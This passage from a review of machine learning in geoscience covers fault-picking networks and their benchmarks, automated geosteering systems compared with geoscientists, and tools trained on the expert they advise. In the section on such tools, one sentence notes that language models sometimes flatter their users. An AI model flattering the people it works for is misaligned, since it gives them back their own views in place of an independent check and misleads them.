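Distance measures handle the shift better. One version of the Hausdorff distance averages the distance from each of the network's fault pixels to the nearest labelled pixel, does the same in the other direction, and uses the larger average. For the shifted line, the result is one pixel. But stray marks can ruin the score of a slice with few faults, because they lie far from any of them.

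Quesada and colleagues show two fault predictions with almost equal Dice scores, 0.134 and 0.133, but Hausdorff distances of 72.5 and 29.0. The second looked closer to the label, though in another pair the prediction that looked closer had the worse Hausdorff distance. They recommend reporting several measures and inspecting the predictions visually.

### What happens on a new survey

The same benchmark is the most thorough test of domain shift in fault picking. Quesada and colleagues trained eight network designs in more than 200 set-ups, using FaultSeg3D, the F3 labels from CRACKS, and Thebe, a gas field off north-west Australia where experts had labelled 1,803 slices. They had few datasets to choose from because only eight of the 74 used for this task have both public images and public labels, and four of those eight are synthetic.

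These are the Dice scores of one network design, a U-Net:

| Training data | Tested on FaultSeg3D | Tested on F3 | Tested on Thebe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaultSeg3D | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| F3 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Thebe | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| FaultSeg3D, then F3 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| F3, then FaultSeg3D | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| FaultSeg3D, then Thebe | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Because Dice penalizes errors on thin lines so heavily, a score of 0.33 doesn't mean that the network found a third of the faults. Comparisons within a column are more informative. The network trained on F3 did fairly well on F3 slices it hadn't been trained on, but scored close to zero on Thebe. Testing it only on F3 would not have revealed this failure.

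Training on synthetic data first improved results on one real survey but not on the other. A network trained on the synthetic FaultSeg3D data and then fine-tuned on F3 (trained further on F3's labels) scored 0.38, compared with 0.33 for training on F3 alone. On Thebe, training on FaultSeg3D first lowered the score from 0.18 to 0.16. Quesada and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the images. Echo strengths vary far less in the Thebe data, with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 1.15 for F3 and 1.05 for FaultSeg3D, so filters suited to one survey may respond poorly to another.

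Fine-tuning also erased much of what the networks had learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The benchmark's headline figure is a loss of up to 75% of the Dice score on the original data, but some of the U-Net results are worse. Fine-tuning on F3 cut the FaultSeg3D score from 0.42 to 0.08, a loss of about 80%, and fine-tuning on FaultSeg3D cut the F3 score from 0.33 to 0.03, a loss of more than 90%. A company that adapts its network to each new survey therefore needs to keep the old versions and can't assume that an earlier validation still applies.

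The networks also reproduced the fault shapes typical of their latest training data. Thebe has long, continuous faults, while the F3 labels show short, jagged ones. Networks trained only on Thebe drew 1.65 times the labelled length of fault there. After fine-tuning on F3, they drew 0.56 times the labelled length on the same Thebe slices, and their faults pointed in the right directions less often. Similarly, the thrust specialist in the 2007 experiment marked thrusts where the model had no faults. A network's bias is easier to measure than a person's, but it affects every slice the network processes.

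Network design also affected the shape of the predicted faults. Whatever the training data, DeepLab drew faults with stair-like edges, SegFormer drew thick blobs, and U-Nets drew thin lines. Someone who uses these shapes in a stability calculation could mistake the stair steps for real bends in the fault.

Quesada and colleagues also tried domain adaptation, which trains a network to reduce the differences between two datasets. For the move from FaultSeg3D to Thebe, the better of two adaptation methods scored 0.32, against 0.16 for ordinary fine-tuning. For the move to F3, which is more like FaultSeg3D, adaptation scored 0.16, against 0.38 for fine-tuning. They suggest fine-tuning when datasets are similar and considering adaptation when they are not. This advice is sensible but rests on two cases. The comparison may also be uneven, since they describe applying adaptation to a smaller U-Net,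 while the fine-tuning scores match those of a larger one.

### How networks estimate their own uncertainty

Interpreters could check a network's output more efficiently if it came with a reliable measure of uncertainty. A single score is a poor guide because neural networks are often badly calibrated. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini compared several alternatives that generate multiple predictions and measure how much they vary.

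In an ensemble, developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini used three. Dropout needs only one network. The software runs the image through it repeatedly, randomly switching off a different set of filters each time. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini used 30 runs for synthetic images and 10 for real ones. In both methods, the average score is the estimate, and the differences between the scores help show where it is uncertain.

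Suppose three networks give one voxel scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another voxel 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Both average 0.5, but for different reasons. The calculation that separates them uses entropy, a measure of how undecided a score is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Model uncertainty is the entropy of the average score minus the average entropy of the separate scores. For the first voxel, this is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. All three networks give scores near 0.5, which suggests that the image is ambiguous and that more training data probably wouldn't help. For the second, it is 0.69 − 0.36 = 0.33. The networks disagree because the training data was consistent with different answers, so labelling more places like this one might resolve the disagreement.

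Mosser and Zabihi Naeini found that a form of dropout and a method that samples a network's weights late in training both gave well-calibrated scores with less computation than the ensemble. They could measure calibration only on synthetic images, where they knew the answers. For real surveys, they had to judge the uncertainty maps by eye.

None of these methods can reveal an error that all the labels share. They estimate which weights are plausible given the training data, and they treat the labels as correct. Suppose everyone who labelled the training images put the fault on the left edge of each blurred zone, when it was actually on the right. All three networks would learn the same rule and might give the left edge 0.95 and the right edge 0.05, so the calculated uncertainty would be low. More labels of the same kind would lower it further.

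Disagreement among labellers is easier to detect. If half had marked one edge and half the other, a well-trained network would score both near 0.5. Developers could also train a separate network on each person's labels, as CRACKS allows, and compare the results. Neither method would detect a mistake that everyone made.

Even well-calibrated voxel scores may not show whether a fault is continuous, which someone planning a storage site wants to know. Continuity depends on many voxels together. If a predicted fault crosses 100 voxels, each with a 97% chance of being on the fault, the chance that it is unbroken could be as high as 97% if the voxels are right or wrong together, but is only about 5% if they are independent. An interpreter can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

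Dou and colleagues found that researchers rarely check calibration, so most published uncertainty maps show only where a network's uncertainty is higher or lower. They also found no workflow that carries uncertainty about faults through to later estimates of rock properties.

### What is ready for use, and where experts still correct it

Fault detection is the task closest to routine use, but Dou and colleagues consider networks nearly plug-and-play only in fairly stable settings, such as shallow faults. Networks still perform poorly on deep faults that return weak echoes, branching systems formed by sideways slip, and thrusts. In noisy data, they can mark many faults that aren't there.

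Better benchmarks would help, but real data have no objectively correct answers, and interpreters' labels are a poor substitute. Interpreters disagree with one another and usually work slice by slice, so their faults may not join up in three dimensions. Labelling an entire volume in 3-D costs too much. Dou and colleagues propose blind tests on several surveys that no developer has had access to, with scores for whether faults connect properly. These tests would prevent leakage and expose domain shift, though the answers would still be interpreters' opinions.

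For everyday use, they recommend letting the network pick faults first and having experts correct its picks where its uncertainty is highest. This makes good use of an expert's time, but it would miss errors shared by all the labels, because the network's uncertainty about those is low. Experts should also check some of the places where uncertainty is low.

Carpentier, van Wees and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-assisted conditioning and geological interpretation workflow*, give an example of expert correction in practice. Most of them work at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, and they aim to reuse old onshore surveys for geothermal energy and underground heat storage. Their software removes noise, fills gaps in the recording, and then picks horizons and faults.

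The network used to pick horizons in a survey near Leeuwarden was trained on only 11 slices, about 1% of the total. The labels came from existing national models of the subsurface. The shallow model was based entirely on boreholes, and in many places its layers did not match the local reflections. The network learned this mismatch and reproduced it across the survey, and the results looked consistent and plausible in 3-D.

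Experts noticed the problem by comparing the horizons with the seismic image. They redrew the incorrect labels with a tool that snaps a line to the nearest strong reflection, then retrained the network. The new interpretation correctly followed the reflection at the top of one shallow formation and also picked out a buried glacial valley. Correcting the labels improved the interpretation across the whole survey, so the experts didn't have to fix the same error in the output slice by slice.

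Filling gaps with a network makes this kind of check less independent. At Waalwijk, another of their surveys, the shallow recording had many gaps, which a network filled with patterns that fit the surrounding data. An interpreter who checks a horizon there is partly comparing one network's output with another's, and should also look at the original recording.

The evidence for faults is thinner. Carpentier and colleagues applied a network trained on synthetic faults and fine-tuned on offshore F3 data to the onshore Waalwijk survey. They resampled the survey to match the spacing of the training data, which is a sensible precaution against domain shift. They describe the resulting faults as consistent and plausible, but they give no accuracy score for them and demonstrate corrections only to horizons. The Leeuwarden horizons also looked consistent and plausible, but comparing them with the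 reflections showed that they were inaccurate. A misplaced fault can be harder to catch because a blurred zone may have no clear reflection to compare it with.

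## Steering a well: a decision system tested against geoscientists

Geosteering means adjusting a well's path during drilling, using measurements taken near the drill bit, to keep the well in the most productive layer. It is most common in oil and gas, but also has uses in geothermal energy and carbon storage. The target may be only a few metres thick, and the team may not know its depth to within a few metres.

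Each choice of direction affects later ones in two ways. A well can bend only slightly over a given length, so a team that steers towards an upper layer may be unable to reach a lower one. The instruments sense only the rock around the path, so the path determines what the team learns. A good move may therefore earn nothing at first, as when the team drills through barren shale to reach sand beyond it.

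In 2019, Sergey Alyaev, of the Norwegian research centre NORCE, and colleagues compared geoscientists with DSS-1, a program that makes these choices automatically. They used a simulated well whose true geology they knew, so they could score every decision exactly (Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues, *Man vs machine*, 2020).

### How DSS-1 chooses a move

The simulated ground had five layers of alternating shale and sand, with two sand layers to aim for. DSS-1 started with 120 models of these layers, each with different depths and thicknesses. As the well advanced, a simulated electromagnetic tool sensed the rock up to 4.8 metres away, and a method called the ensemble Kalman filter used the readings to correct the models.

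The filter first calculates what the tool should have read if each model were true. It then shifts each model to reduce the mismatch with the actual reading. For a tool that measures the depth of a layer's top directly, the shift is

shift = [model variance / (model variance + error variance)] × (measured depth − model's depth).

If the models' depths have a standard deviation of 2 metres and the tool's error is 1 metre, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the layer in a model is 3 metres too deep, the filter moves it up by 2.4 metres. The full method also adds a little random error to each comparison to keep the models' spread realistic. If, across the 120 models, the layer's depth at the bit tends to match its depth further ahead, the filter shifts the layer there too.

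The scoring rule stood in for the well's financial value. Each metre drilled in sand earned h points, where h was the thickness of the layer in metres. The reward doubled to 2h between 0.5 and 1.5 metres below the top of the sand. The rule subtracted 0.086 points for every metre drilled, in any rock.

To choose a move, DSS-1 uses dynamic programming, which finds the best path by working backwards from the end of the well. It does this separately for each model, then picks the next move with the highest average value:

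value of a move = average over 120 models of (points for the next segment + 0.9 × points for the best path after it).

This is optimistic because it gives each model its own best path, as if the team would know after one more segment which model was true. The factor of 0.9 partly offsets this by reducing the value of later gains.

Suppose the bit is in shale, with two 30-metre segments left, and only steering down could reach sand. The next segment would lose 30 × 0.086 = 2.58 points and gain none. In some models, the last segment would run through the highest-scoring part of a 4-metre sand layer and earn 30 × 8 − 2.58 = 237.42 points. In the others, the best plan would be to stop after the next segment. Stopping now is worth 0. If only one of the 120 models contains the sand, steering down is worth −2.58 + 0.9 × 237.42 / 120 = −0.80, so DSS-1 stops. If two models contain it, steering down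 is worth +0.98, so DSS-1 keeps drilling. A single model can change the decision, so the choice of starting models is important.

### The 2019 experiment

The researchers ran the experiment as a contest at a geosteering workshop in Stavanger. Participants used a web application that overlaid the 120 models, updated them after each move and showed the range of scores a planned path might earn. They had 15 minutes to practise, then played three rounds of about six minutes, each with up to 14 decisions.

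Of the 75 people at the workshop, 55 finished all three rounds. The researchers kept 29 of them for the comparison, leaving out those who never reached sand or had software problems. The lower sand layer was the better target in the first round and the upper one in the second. The third round repeated the second, but the participants weren't told.

The scores are percentages of the best possible result for someone who knew the true geology:

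| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 (same as round 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSS-1 | 62% | 78% | 78% | 72.5% |
| Highest-scoring person | 92% | 75% | 68% | 78.6% |
| Second-highest person | 70% | 76% | 62% | 69.4% |
| Median person | 31% | 55% | 69% | 51.7% |
| Person with the largest change between rounds 2 and 3 | 50% | 79% | 21% | 49.7% |

DSS-1 beat 28 of the 29 people on average score. Five people beat it in a single round, but nobody did so twice.

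The last two rounds were identical, and DSS-1 took the same path in both because it always makes the same decisions from the same inputs. Only two people kept their two paths within half a metre of each other on average, and both had much lower total scores than DSS-1. Across all 29 people, the median change in score between the two rounds was 7 percentage points.

Measuring consistency can reveal poor decisions even when nobody knows the true geology, as on a real well. If someone makes two different choices from the same information, both can be right only if the choices are about equally good. But consistency doesn't show that decisions are good, since a program that always stopped at the first step would be perfectly consistent and never reach the sand.

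### How far the result reaches

Excluding people who never reached sand raised the human average, because they would have scored badly. But the researchers also lowered it by excluding someone with technical problems who had averaged 73.6%, slightly more than DSS-1.

A larger weakness is that the experiment tested DSS-1 on only two geological cases. The third round repeated the case on which DSS-1 did better, so that case counted twice. The repeat helped measure people's consistency but added no information about DSS-1. If the two cases had equal weight, DSS-1 would average about 70% and still be second, but its lead over the next person would shrink from three points to less than one. Its lead over the median person would still be large.

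The contest also suited DSS-1 unusually well. The researchers drew the true geology from the same distribution as the 120 starting models, so the program's assumptions about what was plausible were correct. Participants could gain nothing from knowing how sand layers behave in a particular region, or from suspecting a fault that none of the models contained. For each decision, the program could evaluate the scoring rule up to 100,000 times, while participants had about 26 seconds on unfamiliar software. In a survey afterwards, the 21 respondents rated the two displays of uncertainty least useful, so the interface may explain part of the gap.

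*Man vs machine* concluded that people's highest-scoring strategy, betting early on one layer, relied on chance. In a later, more cautious version, *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering*, Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues (2020) added that, according to interviews, the contest led some participants to take more risks than they would at work. They wrote that the experiment could not support conclusions about practical geosteering and that they would expect experts to outperform the system on a real well.

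The result supports the narrower claim that a program can choose the next move better than most geoscientists working quickly, provided the set of possible geologies is right and the goal is a known formula. The experiment did not test whether experts would do better with DSS-1's advice, because participants never saw its recommendations.

### Robots in the Geosteering World Cup

Later systems replaced both parts of DSS-1. Muhammad, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *High-Precision Geosteering via Reinforcement Learning and Particle Filters*, used a particle filter to work out where the well was. A particle filter keeps many possible positions for the layer and weights each by how well it fits the latest gamma-ray log. It periodically discards unlikely positions and copies likely ones. It can represent two quite different possibilities, such as a well just above the target or just below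 it, because it doesn't assume, as Kalman methods do, that uncertainties follow a bell curve. The system chose moves using reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from thousands of simulated wells which moves lead to high rewards.

The researchers drew the system's human competitors from the Geosteering World Cup, a contest run by the software company ROGII. *Analyzing expert decision-making in geosteering* covers 349 participants in the 2021 contest and reports that geosteerers often worked without clear objectives or a proper estimate of uncertainty. Many competitors' wells strayed from the productive rock, according to JPT's *A Study Suggests Geosteers Often Are Missing the Target*.

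In *Geosteering Robot Powered by Multiple Probabilistic Interpretation and Artificial Intelligence*, Muhammad, Cheraghi and colleagues ran their robot 1,000 times in a simulated copy of the contest. In the median run, 77.3% of the well was in the reservoir, which would have placed the robot in the top 14% of human experts. The robot took about 4 seconds per decision, while competitors had 2 minutes.

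The robot's best run beat every expert, but this is a weak comparison because it sets the best of 1,000 attempts against people's contest results. The spread of results also shows that automation doesn't guarantee DSS-1's consistency. Djecta, Alyaev and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Well Placement*, add that the robot ran after the contest with noise-free measurements, conditions they call "idealistic".

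Djecta and colleagues tested a newer robot in ROGII's industrial simulator, whose noise differed from the noise in the robot's training. This is a better check for domain shift, though the wells were still simulated. *Decision-Driven Geosteering Under Uncertainty* (Djecta, Alyaev and colleagues, 2026) then compared three ways of choosing moves from the same particle filter. The most transparent method, a form of dynamic programming, had the lowest median score. A reinforcement-learning network performed best and steered most smoothly, with a score for abrupt changes of 0.8 against 1.32 for dynamic programming, but the reasons for its choices are harder to inspect.

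### When the assumed geology is wrong

In *A Generative-AI Modeling Framework for Explainable Decision Support in Complex Geosteering Scenarios*, Alyaev, Fossum and colleagues (2025) tried to make recommendations easier to understand. They trained a neural network to turn lists of 60 numbers into realistic cross-sections of buried river channels. The system updates 250 of these cross-sections with an ensemble Kalman filter and recommends a move much as DSS-1 does. Its display maps the probability of sand and draws the best path for each cross-section, so the team can see, for example, that most paths head for an upper channel.

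They also tested what happens when the starting models are biased, by changing 15 of the 60 numbers that defined the true geology. The new geology had much thicker sand in the lower part of the section. As in the original case, the readings indicated sand above the bit, and the system recommended steering up. The well then stayed in the upper sand and missed the better target. The tool was already sensitive to the lower layer by step 19, but the models differed too much from the true geology for the filter to place that sand correctly. The lower sand appeared in the models only after the well had passed above it.

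The filter's formula helps explain why such errors can persist. In the earlier example, the models' depths had a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a model that was 3 metres off moved by 2.4 metres. If the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.2 metres, the fraction falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 1), or about 0.04, and the same error moves the model by only 12 centimetres. The filter measures certainty by how closely the models agree, so it now gives new evidence little weight, much as an anchored interpreter does. In further tests with geology far from the starting models, Alyaev and colleagues found cases where the models agreed closely but matched the data poorly. They suggest using more models or a particle filter.

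An explanation based on the models can't reveal something missing from all of them. In the biased test, the map of sand probability would have given a team a clear reason to stay in the upper layer. The system was also consistent throughout, so the team would have had no inconsistency to alert them.

### Field trials and the human check

Service companies already steer real wells this way. In *Making automated reservoir navigation a reality*, Gatzen, Holbrough and Karimi describe a system made by their employer, Baker Hughes. In 2021, it ran in "shadow mode" on a North Sea well, making recommendations while people steered. The company estimates that following them would have recovered another 100,000 barrels, but nobody drilled the recommended path to test this. Later, on Equinor's Johan Sverdrup platform, the system placed 1,339 metres of well an average of less than 1 metre from the top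 of the reservoir, after people approved its recommendations. The time per decision fell from 13 minutes to one.

Other companies report similar successes:

- Off Malaysia, an SLB system made four changes of direction, each decided in under 20 seconds, and kept the well within 3 metres above the base of the reservoir, according to SLB's *Major operator drills Asia's first well section delivered with autonomous geosteering*.
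- In Libya, another SLB system kept a well entirely inside a reservoir layer 12 feet (3.7 metres) thick, according to SLB's *SOC delivers MENA's first fully autonomous geosteered section with realtime petrophysical assurance*.
- Off Guyana, an automated system placed about 470 metres of an ExxonMobil well in the reservoir, and the section took about 15% less time than planned, according to JPT's *Halliburton Reports Fully Automated Well Placement Offshore Guyana*. The driller never had to intervene on the controls in that section, Offshore adds.

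These accounts show that the technology works on real rigs, but not that it steers better than geoscientists, because no one drilled a matching well without it and companies have little reason to publicise failures.

There is still a good case for giving a tool more weight than the expert on routine moves. The tool applies the same rule at any hour, and the bit keeps drilling while people deliberate. At 35 metres an hour, a speed Gatzen and colleagues give for some offshore wells, the bit advances about 7.6 metres during a 13-minute discussion. An expert who overrules a good recommendation on a hunch may also bring back the inconsistency that the tool removed.

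The expert can add more by checking the models behind the recommendation. Before drilling, the team can ask whether the models include every plausible structure. Schaaf and Bond's students arranged the Gullfaks faults in 11 ways, and a set of 120 models based on one arrangement would leave out the other ten. During drilling, the team can compare each new reading with the range the models predicted. A run of readings outside that range is a reason to stop following the tool and rebuild the models, even if its recommendations look sensible.

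The Baker Hughes workflow makes this check less likely. Gatzen and colleagues list as an advantage that the team can "simply approve or reject" recommendations without interpreting the incoming data. The Guyana system removed the handoff between the geologists who interpret data and the drillers who act on it. Both changes save time, but they also remove chances for a geologist to notice that the rock doesn't match any of the models.

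## Tools that learn from the expert they advise

Most of the tools described so far learned from simulations or from other people's labels. Developers can also train a tool on its intended user's goals, past choices or fault picks. This can save an expert a lot of routine work, but an expert who treats the output as a second opinion is partly getting their own judgment back. Accurate training is enough to cause this, even if the tool doesn't flatter its user the way language models sometimes do.

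### How experts choose where to measure

Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on robots that help geoscientists collect field data. Cristina Wilson, who led the 2019 review of geologists' biases, and her co-workers began by studying how experts choose measurement sites without advice.

In *Spatially and temporally distributed data foraging decisions in disciplinary field science*, Wilson, Qian and colleagues (2021) gave 39 geoscientists the hypothesis that sand on a simulated dune gets stronger as it gets damper, up to a point where more water makes no difference. The experts could measure at 22 sites, from the dry crest to the damp ground between dunes. Each expert made a plan, then saw the results one site at a time and could change the plan or stop at any time. Without knowing it, 19 of them received data that contradicted the hypothesis. Those data followed a pattern a robot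 had found at White Sands, New Mexico, where strength peaked in slightly damp sand and then fell a little.

Each of the 39 people planned to take the same number of measurements at every site, usually three to five, and 34 spaced their sites roughly evenly. They changed these plans very little in response to new data. Nine never changed theirs. Of the 30 who did, 23 finished the original plan before adding anything, and 20 kept to the same number of measurements per site.

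This anchoring did little harm. In the researchers' simulations, evenly spaced sites captured the overall pattern better than random ones, and 31 of the 39 experts reached the right conclusion. But evenly spaced sites worked well because strength changed gradually along the dune, and they could miss a sharp local change. All 39 experts were moderately or very confident, including the eight who were wrong, so their confidence did not indicate who was right.

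In a follow-up, *Understanding Human Dynamic Sampling Objectives to Enable Robot-assisted Scientific Decision Making*, Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2023) gave a similar task to 108 people with at least a bachelor's degree in a geoscience field. The results were less reassuring: 49 of the 55 participants whose data supported the hypothesis reached the correct conclusion, but 22 of the 53 whose data contradicted it failed to reject it.

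It isn't clear why so many made this mistake. In the earlier experiment, only one of the 19 people with contradictory data made it, while seven of the other 20 rejected a hypothesis that their data supported. The later experiment ran online and asked for a confidence rating after each set of results, but neither change obviously explains the reversal.

### A model of the expert's next choice

Liu and colleagues then built a model to predict where an expert would measure next. While data are scarce, it picks the sites where a measurement would add the most information, defined as

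information = e^(−σ²),

where σ² is the variance (the uncertainty) of the estimated average at a site. A variance of 2 gives 0.14 and a variance of 0.1 gives 0.90. A measurement also reduces the uncertainty at nearby sites, so this rule favours gaps in coverage.

Once average information passes 0.5, the model uses a different quantity:

discrepancy = |strength predicted by the hypothesis − strength suggested by the data so far|.

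If the expert has said that the data contradict the hypothesis, the model picks sites where the data are far from the hypothesis's prediction, and if the expert thinks the data support it, the model picks sites where they are close. Suppose the hypothesis predicts a strength of 8 at two sites, and the data so far suggest 7.8 at one and 5 at the other. The model predicts that an expert who doubts the hypothesis will go to the second site and one who believes it will go to the first, where a measurement is least likely to change their mind.

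The experts' behaviour broadly fits this. Doubters chose sites with a median discrepancy of 0.89 and believers chose sites with a median of 0.38, on a scale where 0 is the site with the least discrepancy and 1 is the site with the most. Liu and colleagues call the believers' pattern confirmation bias.

They scored each prediction by its distance from the expert's actual choice:

accuracy = 1 − (distance in sites / 22).

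The information rule averaged 0.91 in the early stage and the discrepancy rule averaged 0.92 in the later one, so a typical prediction was about two sites off. But high scores are easy to get on this scale. Against an expert who chose at random, a tool that always predicted site 11 would average 0.75. The model could predict up to three sites at once, and the paper doesn't specify how it combined their scores. If only the closest prediction counted, a tool that always predicted sites 4, 11 and 19 would average 0.92 against the same random expert.

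The comparison between stages is better evidence. The information rule fell to 0.59 in the later stage, and the discrepancy rule scored only 0.77 in the early one, so experts' priorities seem to shift as data accumulate. *Modelling Experts' Sampling Strategy to Balance Multiple Objectives During Scientific Explorations*, a 2024 paper from the same line of research, reports that experts also balance several objectives, and that the balance depends partly on whether a site with a large potential reward is available.

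### Predicting experts is not the same as advising them

The highest published figure for this approach comes from a project to develop four-legged robots that measure soil strength with their feet as they walk, for eventual use on the Moon and Mars. In the supplementary methods of *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)*, Wilson, Nachon and colleagues (2026) report that their models accurately predicted over 90% of the sites that experts chose, across all their simulated and field studies. That sentence doesn't define how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate. If the figure is based on distance scores like those of Liu and colleagues, it measures the average closeness of the predictions, not the share that were correct.

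The team's field trials suggest that the model matches experts' choices less closely. At White Sands, three geoscientists chose initial sites, and the robot's software then suggested where to measure next, for two to four rounds per geoscientist. The geoscientists accepted a suggestion in six of the nine rounds, which is 67%, though the paper gives 70%. The suggestions they accepted were never the ones the model scored highest. They preferred sites that balanced testing the hypothesis with adding general information, and they changed that balance as data came in. Wilson, Nachon and colleagues conclude that a model with fixed weights does not capture how experts reason.

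On Mount Hood, an icy volcano in Oregon, the mismatch was larger. The model was based on experts' behaviour in places where conditions change smoothly, so it gave information about equal value everywhere along a line. The geoscientist there wanted most measurements at the edges of ice patches and few inside them. This was domain shift in a model of a person's goals. The geoscientist was able to find the wrong assumption because this version of the software explained its suggestions.

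A model that predicted every choice correctly could still be a poor adviser. It would have suggested that the 22 experts who failed to reject a false hypothesis measure where they already planned to, and they would have reached the same wrong conclusion with apparent support from a robot. Using the discrepancy rule as advice could be worse. Believers' choices had a median of 0.38, whereas the rule selects the lowest available values, so an expert who followed it would collect more one-sided data than most believers did unaided.

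Liu and colleagues want robots to understand scientists' reasoning so that they can support it or point out bias, and the LASSIE software can also suggest sites where the data and the hypothesis disagree. The risk comes from judging such tools by how well experts agree with them. In *Human-robot teaming for real-time data foraging decisions* (2022), geoscientists rated a robot's suggestions as high quality and well aligned with their own strategies. The LASSIE workflow uses a scientist's rejections to adjust the model, which should raise acceptance over time whether or not the conclusions improve.

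*Robot-Assisted Exploration Decisions during a Planetary Analog Field Science Campaign* (Rankin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is based on another White Sands trial, which involved three scientists. Ian Rankin told Aerospace America that the robot's measurements helped the scientists decide where to measure next, and that scientist and robot together produced a better understanding of the soil than either would alone. The Aerospace America article does not compare the scientists' conclusions with and without the robot's suggestions.

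Other researchers have judged sampling tools by their results. *Adaptive Sampling* (2021) compared a robot's algorithm with 11 people by the error in the maps they produced. The algorithm beat the average person when its assumptions matched the terrain and roughly equalled the average person otherwise, but it rarely beat the best person. Dobrea (2025) found that a rover able to make its own scientific decisions collected data faster than one that people directed step by step, though faster collection doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The autonomous rover worked from hypotheses about how the site formed rather than from a model of anyone's habits, so its choices could differ more from an expert's.

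### Training a fault network on one interpreter

Interactive training links the user and the tool more closely. An interpreter marks faults on a few slices of a seismic survey, and a network trains on those picks and predicts faults in the rest. The interpreter keeps correcting the predictions and retraining the network until satisfied with the results.

Bluware, which sells software for interactive deep learning, presents the interpreter's influence as an advantage. In *The Role of Bias as a Positive Enabler of Interactive Deep Learning*, its product manager Scotty Salamoff distinguishes this influence from the bias in conventional training, which comes from unbalanced data and makes a network perform poorly on unfamiliar geology. Salamoff argues that bias in interactive training represents the interpreter's experience of which patterns indicate a fault, and that the network becomes more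 useful as it starts to mirror that person's style.

Networks trained on one survey often fail on another, as Quesada and colleagues showed in their benchmark. Training on local picks from someone who knows the area is an obvious remedy. An interpreter who has marked 20 slices well may reasonably want the next 500 marked the same way.

A network trained on an interpreter's picks can't separate the interpreter's knowledge from their mistakes. If the interpreter always misplaces faults in blurred zones, the network learns to do the same, and the interpreter sees nothing to correct. Each cycle of correction removes only the differences the interpreter notices, so the two come to agree even where both are wrong, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

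Salamoff describes an unnamed oil and gas company where geoscientists with different amounts of experience each trained a network on the same area, and the company added the results together. Salamoff reports a clear relationship between experience and the networks' output: experienced interpreters added more detailed labels, which sharpened the combined result. The account includes no figures and no comparison with wells. More detailed labels aren't necessarily more accurate, and in the 2007 experiment by Bond and colleagues, people with over 15 years' experience did no better than students.

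### What agreement is worth

To see how much copying matters, suppose an expert and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a fault cuts a particular layer, and each is right 70% of the time.

If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They agree in 58% of cases, so the chance that they are right when they agree is

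0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%.

If the tool copies the expert half the time and otherwise answers independently, both are right in 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5%. The chance that they are right when they agree falls to 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 75%. If the tool always copies the expert, agreement provides no extra evidence and the chance stays at 70%.

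| How the tool answers | How often they agree | Chance they are right when they agree | Share of the expert's errors on which the tool disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 58% | 84% | 70% |
| Copies the expert half the time | 79% | 75% | 35% |
| Always copies the expert | 100% | 70% | 0% |

The tool is right 70% of the time in every row, so an accuracy test would not distinguish the three cases. The expert and the tool agree more often as the tool becomes less useful for checking the expert's judgement, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of good advice. If the tool always copies the expert, an expert who assumes it is independent will expect to be wrong 16% of the time when the two agree, but will be wrong 30% of the time.

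In practice, even tools that don't learn from their user rarely reach the top row. The same blurred image may mislead both an expert and a network. Evidence from a different source, such as a well or a pressure test, is more likely to have independent errors.

### Do people follow a tool too readily?

The harm also depends on how much people rely on the output. Direct experimental evidence on automation bias among geoscientists is hard to find. In the geosteering contest, participants never saw the program's recommendations. The LASSIE trials recorded whether geoscientists accepted the robot's suggestions, but there were no known right answers against which to judge whether they relied on it too much.

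In a recent experiment outside geoscience, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, 2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from either AI or humans, that was right half the time. Someone who ignored the guidance would match it on about 40 faces. On average, people matched the AI guidance on 48.4 faces and the human guidance on 46.9, a difference small enough to be chance. People gave the uninformative guidance some weight, but not clearly more when it supposedly came from AI.

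Pearson and colleagues also found that people followed correct guidance on about 13 more faces than incorrect guidance, and took this as a sign that people used the guidance strategically. That doesn't follow, because people who ignored the guidance could show a similar difference just by being right more often than wrong. In an earlier study, people judged these faces without guidance and were right about 71% of the time. Anyone who ignored the guidance and judged as well as that would match the correct guidance on about 17 more faces than the incorrect guidance.

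Participants' attitudes mattered more than the source of the guidance. Among people who received AI guidance, those with more positive views of AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Trust in other people showed no such association among those who received human guidance. The researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about AI enthusiasts might explain the result. Judging faces for a £5 fee is also very different from interpreting a familiar survey. An interpreter has more expertise for resisting bad advice, but advice from a network trained on their own picks will seldom look wrong to them.

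Two larger experiments suggest how a geoscience version might work. Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and US to work without a language model or with one of three versions, including one that encouraged them to reflect. The tasks included tests of anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. *Bias in the loop* (2025) varied the quality of AI suggestions for 2,784 people and measured how often they left errors in place and how often they changed things that were right. A trial with interpreters would need both measures, since a warning that makes people reject everything would reduce automation bias without improving their work.

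### Keeping the second opinion separate

One remedy, which takes little time, is for the expert to record a judgement before seeing the tool's output. The tool cannot have influenced that judgement, and a reviewer can later count how often the expert changed it and check whether the changes were improvements.

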